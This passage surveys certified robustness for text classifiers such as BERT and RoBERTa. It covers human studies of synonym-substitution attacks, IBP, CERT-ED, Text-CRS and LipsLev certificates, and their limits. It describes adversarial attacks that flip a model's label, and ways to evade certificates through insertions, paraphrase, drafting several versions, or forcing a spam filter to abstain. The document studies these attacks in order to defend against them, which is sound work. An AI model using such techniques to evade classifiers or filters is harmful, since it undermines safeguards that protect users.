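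Jia and colleagues' rules limit an attacker to one step along a chain at each position, but allow a step at every position. "Jim Carrey shines in this beautiful movie" became "Jim Carrey stars in this handsome movie". Replacing "shines" removes the praise for the actor, since "stars" means only that he is in the film, and "handsome" is fainter praise than "beautiful". If twenty such substitutions each make a lukewarm review slightly less favorable, a reader may reasonably take it for a negative one.

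Two replacements can also change each other's meaning. In the made-up phrase "a light, funny script", "slight" might replace "light" and "odd" might replace "funny". "A slight, funny script" still means the reviewer found it funny, and "a light, odd script" could be praise or criticism, but "a slight, odd script" reads as a complaint. The language-model filter can't catch this because it never checks two substitutes together.

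The risk of changing a text's meaning grows with the number of words replaced. If each replacement keeps the meaning with probability p, independently of the others, all n replacements keep it with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.95, that is about 36% for 20 replacements and 8% for 50.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, applied this formula to four attacks on BERT. They showed crowdworkers single replacements with a few words of context and asked whether the change preserved the meaning. They combined the answers with the number of words each attack usually changes, and estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks contained at least one replacement that did not preserve the meaning.

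That estimate assumes that each replacement is good or bad independently of the others, which Hauser and colleagues admit is false. They argue that the true share of bad attacks is probably higher, since readers get stricter as changes pile up. But if bad replacements cluster in the same texts, that would lower it. For example, if a quarter of the texts received only good replacements and the rest only bad ones, a quarter of the attacks would be valid however many words each one changed, while the formula would give a figure near zero for long texts. The estimate also counts an attack as invalid if one phrase changes its meaning, even when the review as a whole is still clearly negative.

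### What readers made of the rewritten texts

Two other studies had people judge whole attacked texts. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) used the genetic attack with Jia and colleagues' modifications, so it is the closest test of the substitution lists used in the certificates. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) re-examined the original genetic attack and TextFooler. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) had presented TextFooler as preserving both a text's meaning and the label people give it.

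| Study | Substitutes | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | up to 8 counter-fitted neighbours | sentiment of 100 film reviews, 20 volunteers | 92.3% of answers matched the original |
| Mozes and colleagues | the same kind, under Jia and colleagues' rules | sentiment of 170 film reviews, 3 or 4 judges each | matched in 86% of successful attacks, 98% of failed ones |
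| Morris and colleagues | Alzantot and colleagues' | whether meaning survived in 100 film reviews, 10 judges each | 2.70 out of 5 |
| Morris and colleagues | TextFooler's, up to 50 counter-fitted neighbours | the same, for 100 texts from each of three review collections | 3.28 out of 5 |
| Hauser and colleagues | TextFooler's | whether meaning survived 100 single replacements | 24% scored above 5 out of 7 |
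| Hauser and colleagues | PWWS's, from WordNet | the same | 13% scored above 5 out of 7 |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. People who judged sentiment mostly found it unchanged, but those who judged meaning mostly did not find it preserved. Morris and colleagues set the threshold for preserved meaning at 4 ("agree"), and both attacks scored well below it. A review in Mozes and colleagues' study shows how both findings can hold. After the attack, a sentence about one of the dullest movies the reviewer had ever seen ended with "the dullest cinema i ve always observed". Its naturalness score fell from 4.5 to 1.5 out of 5, but its sentiment score barely moved, from 1.9 to 1.8.

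The wording of the question matters too. Alzantot and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar the two versions were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and described the average of 2.23 as a small difference. Morris and colleagues object that people call two texts similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. They highlighted the changes and asked directly whether the meaning had stayed the same. Still, typically only about half the judges gave the most common answer, so there may be no clear answer to which texts keep their meaning.

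There is fairly good evidence that attacked reviews usually keep their sentiment label. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), judges were only 2% less accurate on attacked IMDB reviews than on unaltered ones. However, *Elephant in the Room* (2020) compared several attacks and concluded that all of them partly "cheat" by flipping the sentiment itself.

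However, the certificates rest on a stronger assumption than that substitutions usually keep the meaning. Alzantot and colleagues allowed changes to at most 20% of the words, and about 14% of the words had changed in Mozes and colleagues' failed attacks that kept the sentiment. A certificate covers the worst case for the network, including texts in which every replaceable word changes at once. The attacks also searched for texts that mislead a network, not a reader. A proper test of the premises would require searching each perturbation set for the text most likely to mislead a reader. None of these studies did this, so their human evidence describes something closer to an average case for readers.

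When an attack succeeded in Mozes and colleagues' study, readers were also more likely to disagree with the original label, hence the gap between 86% and 98%. Some of the network's "errors" may therefore have been correct answers, because the substitutions had changed the review's meaning. These reviews may also have been ambiguous from the start, so that substitutions easily swayed both people and networks.

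### When the label depends on one word

In natural language inference the label can't rely on repetition, because a hypothesis of eight words states each fact once. A replacement that makes no difference to a film review can change the correct answer here:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| A man is playing a guitar | A man is playing an instrument | yes |
| A man is playing a guitar | A man is playing a violin | no |
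| Nobody is playing a guitar | Nobody is playing a guitar | yes |
| Nobody is playing a guitar | Nobody is playing an instrument | no |

Replacing "instrument" with the related word "violin" doesn't change the sentiment of a review that complains about the hero's playing, but it can change whether one sentence follows from another. If a man is playing a guitar, it follows that he is playing an instrument, but not that he is playing a violin. If a substitution list let "violin" replace "instrument", a network that classified both of these pairs correctly could not be certified on the first. A network that was certified on it would have to classify "a man is playing a violin" as following from "a man is playing a guitar", so the certificate would prove that the network makes a mistake.

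Allowing only replacements with more general words doesn't help. Such a replacement is safe for the man with the guitar, since anyone who plays a guitar plays an instrument. It fails in the sentences with "nobody", because people who aren't playing guitars may be playing drums. Whether a replacement is harmless depends on the sentence and the premise, so no fixed list of word pairs is right for every case.

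Even "runner" and "racer", the pair in Alzantot and colleagues' example, may not be interchangeable. Someone who strives for a finish line is probably in a race, but the premise doesn't strictly imply it. Alzantot and colleagues' volunteers judged only film reviews, and Morris and colleagues collected no human ratings for their two entailment collections. Jia and colleagues' certified 72.7% on sentence pairs therefore has less support from human judgments than their 74.2% on reviews, even though a substitution can more easily change the label of a sentence pair.

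### Lists that are too long or too short

If a substitution list is too long, training forces the network to ignore real differences in meaning. Suppose a share q of the test texts have at least one allowed rewording with a different correct label. A classifier that labeled every possible text correctly would fail the robustness test on all of these, so its robust accuracy would be 1 − q. A classifier could score higher only by mislabeling some texts.

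Mozes and colleagues' figures give a very rough estimate of q for film reviews. The genetic attack succeeded on 38.2% of the reviews, and readers disagreed with the original label in 14% of those cases and in 2% of the failures. That is about 7% of all the reviews, which would cap a film-review classifier's robust accuracy at about 93%. Each text had only three or four judges, so some of the disagreement is surely noise, but q could also be higher, since the attack tried only a small part of each perturbation set. Jia and colleagues' best network, at about 75%, is well below this limit, so bad substitutes can't be the main reason for its failures on the test. They may still have lowered its clean accuracy by training it to treat "bad" and "wicked" as the same evidence.

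A short list can leave out words that would keep the meaning. Nearly half the words in Jia and colleagues' vocabulary have no neighbours, so a certificate doesn't cover any synonym that a writer might use for them. Shorter lists also make a network look better, because removing substitutes can raise its robust accuracy but never lower it. With no substitutes left, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. Certified accuracies are therefore comparable only when they are based on the same lists.

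Morris and colleagues measured how much this choice matters. They asked people which word pairs were interchangeable and raised TextFooler's minimum similarity between word vectors from 0.5 to 0.9, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. They also required whole sentences to be more similar and added a grammar checker. On film reviews, the average rating for preserved meaning rose from 3.41 to 4.06, just above the minimum they had set, and the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. When they removed only the limit on word similarity, the success rate rose to 87.1%.

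Most of TextFooler's success thus came from words that people don't accept as synonyms. This weakens the case for certifiably robust training more than any doubt about the bounds does. An ordinary BERT already resisted most of the attacks that used close synonyms, whereas Jia and colleagues' convolutional network lost 8 points of clean accuracy to withstand substitutions from a much longer list. But an attack's failure to find a substitution that changes the prediction doesn't prove that none exists. Hauser and colleagues also point out that the stricter limit excludes replacements with lower similarity that their judges had accepted.

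### Certifying a better list

IBP works for any substitution sets, so anyone with a better list can use the same method to compute new certificates. At Jia and colleagues' speed of 5 seconds per 1,000 reviews, this would take about two minutes for all 25,000 test reviews. If the new list only removes words, the old certificates remain valid. If it adds words, the boxes grow, and the network will probably need retraining before IBP can certify as many texts as before.

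The main expense would be having people judge the list of allowed substitutions. About 25,600 of the 50,000 words in Jia and colleagues' vocabulary have between one and eight neighbours, which makes at most about 205,000 word pairs. Morris and colleagues paid two cents for each judgement of a word pair. At that price, ten judgements per pair would cost at most about $41,000, which a large company could easily afford.

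But judging word pairs without context is not enough. Hauser and colleagues found that WordNet substitutes received an average rating of 3.83 out of 7 when shown in isolation, but only 2.70 when shown in their sentences. Judging replacements in context must be repeated for every text. A review with 100 replaceable words and four substitutes for each has 400 replacements, which would cost $80 to judge at the same price, and 25,000 such reviews would cost $2 million. A program that works out which sense a word has in its sentence could do this far more cheaply. Chiang and Lee recommend taking word senses into account, but they also advise researchers to check any automatic method with people or controlled experiments, because commonly used similarity measures had failed such checks.

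Better lists would not solve the problem of combinations. The perturbation set contains every combination of the listed words, so if "slight" and "odd" are harmless separately but not together, the list must either include the bad pair or drop a harmless word. A substitution budget partly helps by limiting how far small changes can add up. If each replacement independently has a 95% chance of being harmless, a text with three replacements has an 86% chance of containing no harmful ones, compared with 8% for a text with 50. Huang and colleagues' simplex and Xu and colleagues' dynamic programming can both certify robustness under such a budget.

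## Which inputs and attacks does the guarantee not cover?

Even a perfect list of synonyms would leave most possible rewordings uncovered. Jia and colleagues' bound covers every text in the perturbation set and no others. An attacker can leave that set by using an unlisted word, by inserting, deleting, moving or misspelling words, or by rewriting whole sentences.

### Words off the list

IBP sometimes covers an unlisted word by chance, because its certificate holds for every vector in the box. In the "great film" example, IBP certified the prediction once the boxes used the coordinates (v₁ + v₂, v₂ − v₁). If "superb" had the vector (1.5, 0), it would become (1.5, −1.5), which lies in the box around "great", "good" and "grand", so the certificate would also cover "superb film". This is rare when there are many coordinates. A word with an independent 90% chance of fitting each interval would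 fit all of 100 intervals about once in 38,000 times.

Training on one list of substitutes may still protect against substitutes from another, but the guarantee doesn't cover them. In Bouri and Saoud's tests, an IBP-trained convolutional network kept 75.9% accuracy on film reviews under the PSO attack, which draws its substitutes from a different dictionary, though a better search might lower that figure. Random masking gives a guarantee that covers replacement with any word, but only at a few positions.

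### Why one extra word voids the proof

A substitution certificate no longer applies if an attacker inserts even one word, as Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED*. IBP gives each position its own box, and an insertion pushes every later word into the next word's box. Abad Rocamora and colleagues add that larger boxes wouldn't solve the problem, because boxes that allowed any word at any position would cover every text of that length, including texts with the opposite label.

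In Jia and colleagues' experiments, misspelling a word can have the same effect as deleting it. Their program removes words outside its vocabulary, so if an attacker changes "terrible" to "terribel", the network doesn't receive the word at all. The earlier certificates against typing errors cover such changes, but they apply to other networks and don't cover synonym substitutions.

### Deleting words from a premise

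How a network should respond to deleted words is less obvious. Deleting "not" ought to change many answers, so requiring the label to stay the same would be a mistake. For natural language inference, Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, required only that deleting words from the premise never make the network more confident in its original answer.

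Ordinary networks often fail to become less confident when words are deleted from their input. One was 86.4% confident that "A little boy in a blue shirt holding a toy" entails "A boy dressed in blue holds a toy", and its confidence rose to 91.9% after part of the premise was deleted. For a fifth of the SNLI test pairs, a search could delete at least 78% of the premise without lowering the network's confidence.

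Welbl and colleagues certified the decomposable attention model against word deletions. When one word is deleted, the attention weights of the others keep their proportions and only need rescaling. For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, deleting the third word changes the other two to 0.625 and 0.375. Their method computes this exactly for each possible deletion, encloses the results in a box and uses IBP for the remaining layers. It bounds the effect of several deletions in a similar way.

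The table gives percentages on SNLI. The last three columns count pairs that the network labels correctly and on which it meets the requirement. "Short" means sequences of up to 12 words, for which the researchers could check every deletion.

| Training | Accuracy | Proved, all | Proved, short | Exact, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.2 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Adversarial | 76.1 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 31.9 |
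| IBP | 75.5 | 18.4 | 19.3 | 20.7 |

IBP training gave by far the most proofs. On short sequences, however, the adversarially trained network met the requirement more often than the IBP-trained one, but IBP's bounds were too loose to prove it. On MNLI, IBP training raised the proved share from 7.8% to 17.4% but cut accuracy from 60.0% to 45.0%, not far above guessing among three labels.

This certificate doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same. If deletions lower the network's confidence in "entailment" from 86% to 20%, the label changes, but the network still meets the requirement. A network that gave every pair the same probabilities would also meet it.

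### Moving and inserting words

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, use randomized smoothing to certify four kinds of edit, with different random changes for each:

- for synonyms, the program replaces words at random and favours close synonyms
- for reordering, it shuffles words within groups
- for insertions, it shuffles the whole text and adds noise to the word vectors
- for deletions, it shuffles the whole text and blanks out random words

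For BERT on 500 IMDB reviews, the reported certified accuracies are 89.6% for synonyms, 92.2% for reordering, 90.8% for insertion and 91.4% for deletion. Ordinary BERT had 91.5% clean accuracy. But certified accuracy is defined here with no minimum on how much change a certificate must allow, and for insertions that amount may be too small to be useful.

The insertion certificate also limits how far words may move in total. If a text fills all n of the network's positions, inserting a word at the front moves the new word's slot n − 1 places, from the end to the beginning, and each of the other n − 1 words one place, for a total of 2(n − 1). The certified limit is at most n, even for a unanimous vote, so the certificate does not cover this insertion when n is greater than 2. Huang, Marchant and colleagues likewise call the certificates vacuous against their attacker for texts of more than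 two words.

A better proof might recover much of the loss. If the program shuffles the whole text at random, every reordering produces the same pool of copies, so moving words can't affect the vote. But the base model then reads the words in random order and can't tell "funny, not boring" from "boring, not funny".

### Any edit, but only a few

CERT-ED makes random copies by deleting each word with a fixed probability p and closing the gaps. If a copy happens to delete every word that the attacker changed, it is the same copy that the original text could have produced. For r replaced words, this happens with probability pʳ, so no label's vote share can move by more than 1 − pʳ. The lead of the winning label can shrink by twice that amount. The answer is therefore safe for every r up to

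log(1 − lead/2) / log p

rounded down. Huang, Marchant and colleagues prove that the same limit holds for any mixture of replacements, insertions and deletions. With p = 0.9, a lead of 0.5 covers two edits. Even a unanimous vote covers only six.

The table shows test results for CERT-ED with RoBERTa at 95% confidence. Accuracies are in percent, and the last column gives the number of edits covered for the median text. LUN and SatNews are datasets for detecting unreliable news.

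| Collection | Average words | Ordinary RoBERTa | CERT-ED | Edits covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5 | 88.3 | 2 |
| Spam emails | 228 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.2 | 92.1 | 8 |

Covering unlisted words and insertions thus meant accepting a very small edit limit, a statistical guarantee and thousands of votes per text. For the median IMDB review, CERT-ED's certificate covers at least 10¹⁴ texts, while Jia and colleagues' lists allow a median of 10³¹. Neither set contains the other, because only CERT-ED covers the insertion of "not" and only the synonym lists cover fifty replacements at once. An attacker who exceeds this edit limit can still do much damage. TextFooler reduced accuracy on IMDB to 54.0% for CERT-ED and 8.0% for ordinary RoBERTa.

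A few unrestricted edits can also change the correct label. Inserting "not" into "a good film" reverses its meaning, so a classifier certified to keep the same label under any one-word edit must mislabel one of the two versions. Huang, Marchant and colleagues acknowledge that sentiment may depend on one adjective, whereas signs of fake news tend to be spread across the text. This may be why CERT-ED lost the most accuracy on IMDB.

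High deletion rates are also a bigger problem for short texts. Deleting 90% of the words leaves about 23 words of an average IMDB review but only four of an average AG News article. *AdaptDel* (2025) varies the deletion rate with the length of the text.

### Edits to single characters

LipsLev, a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, gives certificates against character edits without random sampling. It relies on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the usual definition requires numerical inputs. LipsLev measures changes to text by the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another.

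For a network with one convolutional layer, the correct label's lead over label k can change per edit by at most

G = ‖w_y − w_k‖ · M(K) · M(E)

M(E) limits how much one edit changes the sequence of character vectors. M(K) limits how much the convolutional layer can magnify that change, and the first factor does the same for the final layer. The network can handle an insertion, even though it shifts the later characters, because the network adds up the results from all positions at the end. During training, the program divides each layer's output by that layer's factor. This keeps G at or below 1, so a lead of 2.4 certifies at least two edits.

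The table shows results, in percent, for the version with the highest clean accuracy on each dataset. The exact figure comes from checking every text one edit away. The Fake-News results cover only 50 texts.

| Collection | Clean | Exact, 1 edit | Proved, 1 edit | Proved, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80 | 62.07 | 38.80 | 13.93 |
| SST-2 | 69.95 | 48.78 | 14.57 | 0.73 |
| Fake-News | 100.00 | 86.67 | 85.33 | 68.67 |
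| IMDB | 74.57 | 67.43 | 31.37 | 5.90 |

For single edits on AG News, LipsLev takes about a hundredth of a second per text, while checking every variant takes 29 seconds. A developer who can wait that long would do better with the full check. For two edits, the full check was too slow to finish, so LipsLev's proofs are the only ones available in this comparison.

LipsLev substantially lowers clean accuracy. In a separate comparison on SST-2, ordinary training reached 87.2% accuracy with no certificates, while dividing by the layer factors gave 66.6% accuracy and 7.2% certified. Always predicting the same label would score 55.7%. The method also excludes Transformers, because their rate of change has no general upper limit and their tokenizers group characters before the text reaches the network.

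The guarantee still doesn't cover most paraphrases. "I wanted my money back" and "not worth the ticket" express similar verdicts but share no words. Turning one into the other takes five word edits, more than the two that CERT-ED covers for the median film review. Rewriting two such sentences would exceed even a budget of eight edits. Nobody can list every sentence with the same meaning, either.

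### One text and one network

Huang and colleagues' 2019 work on typing errors defines a certificate as holding for a given network and a given input. Further training or compression changes the network's parameters, so the old certificates no longer apply. This is a small problem with IBP, because computing a new certificate takes milliseconds.

The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point to differential privacy, where researchers have developed attacks that exploit rounding. A safer check would require the lower limit on the score to exceed zero by more than the possible rounding error.

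### Texts from another source

Jia and colleagues' certified accuracy of 74.2% is an estimate for IMDB reviews. The same network could have a much higher or lower certified accuracy on product reviews or social media posts, although a certificate for an individual post would still be valid.

Cullen and colleagues warn that the standard test collections are too uniform for results on them to transfer reliably, although the examples they give are image collections. For text, Welbl and colleagues note that networks that rely on accidental cues in one collection fail badly on data without those cues. A film-review network that relies on a director's name, which has no substitutes, may mislabel reviews of the director's first bad film and still certify its answers. The share of certified predictions can therefore stay high while accuracy falls. Detecting the drop requires labelling a sample of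 the new texts. With 400 labels, the margin of error for the accuracy estimate is about 4 percentage points.

An attacker's texts also come from a different source than the test set, even if the topic and style are the same. A test set contains randomly chosen reviews, but an attacker can write several drafts and pick the one that is easiest to alter successfully. If each draft independently has a 25% chance of being misclassified, either as written or after an attack, five drafts give the attacker a 76% chance of having at least one that works.

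### Does certified robustness give security?

A certificate can't show that a text is genuine or that the classifier's answer is correct. A website sees only the version of a review that arrives, so it doesn't know whether someone has altered it. Cullen and colleagues point out that an altered text can also earn a certificate, as can a text that the classifier has labeled wrongly.

If the certificate for an altered text covers the original, the network gives both the same label, so the attack failed. Edit distance is symmetric, so if two edits turn one text into another, two edits can turn it back. Synonym lists may not be symmetric. "Discovered" could be among the eight nearest neighbours of "found" while eight other words are closer to "discovered" than "found" is. If an attacker then replaced "found" with "discovered", the certificate for the altered text would not cover the original.

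A defender can solve this by reversing the lists. For each received word, the program would collect all the words the attacker could have replaced with it and run IBP on those. A certificate would then prove that every possible original text gets the same answer, as long as the attacker used only listed substitutions.

Cullen and colleagues also prove that an input certified under one measure of distance can still be vulnerable to attacks under another. Their theorem concerns numerical distances, such as those between images, but inserted words raise the same problem for text. Zhang, Hong and colleagues tested how well SAFER, which certifies only substitutions, protects against other edits, using edited texts that an ordinary model had misclassified. On average across three collections of texts and two kinds of network, SAFER correctly labelled 80.0% of the reordered texts, 71.8% of those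 with inserted synonyms and 66.8% of those with deleted words.

So some protection carried over, although an attack aimed at SAFER would probably do more damage. CISS did much worse on IMDB, scoring 24.8% to 33.0% on the same kinds of edit. It also scored only 25.6% on TextFooler's substitutions, so the type of edit can't fully explain the low scores.

They also worry that certificates can help an attacker by showing where an attack can't succeed, so they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. For text, the extra help seems modest, because an attacker who knows the network's parameters can compute the certificates anyway, and any other attacker would mainly learn which drafts to discard.

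Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection can improve security, but fear that the word "guarantee" will make users complacent and lead them to neglect other protections. They offer no study of people who use certificates. The concern has some support in research on text, where Bouri and Saoud report accuracy under one attack as certified accuracy. It is a good reason to state exactly which changes a certificate covers, but not to prefer an ordinary network, which the genetic attack reduced to 7.9% accuracy on film reviews.

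### Answers without a certificate

Cullen and colleagues think that when a model is in use, certification gives reliable information only when it fails to produce a certificate. For text, this can be true only of networks that often receive certificates, and Jia and colleagues' ordinary networks do not.

In the published results, IBP proved that 742 of the robust convolutional network's 1,000 answers were both correct and stable. The network mislabelled about 190 of the unaltered reviews, and some of those wrong answers may also be stable. A user without the true labels would therefore see certificates of stability on between 742 and about 932 answers, and none on the other 68 to 258. At the upper end, about a fifth of the certified answers would be wrong.

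An input may lack a certificate because the bounds are loose or, with smoothing, because the method used too few random copies, so a missing certificate doesn't necessarily mean there was an attack or an error. A website could first try a tighter method on reviews without a certificate, then send any that still lack one to a person.

Some classifiers abstain, giving no label when they can't guarantee a stable one. Cullen and colleagues describe image classifiers for which two sufficiently similar inputs never receive different labels, though one may receive no label. An attacker whose changes stay within that similarity limit can cause an abstention but can't switch one label to another. This is safer if a person reviews the abstentions. If a spam filter delivers every message on which it abstains, an attacker can get spam delivered by causing an abstention.
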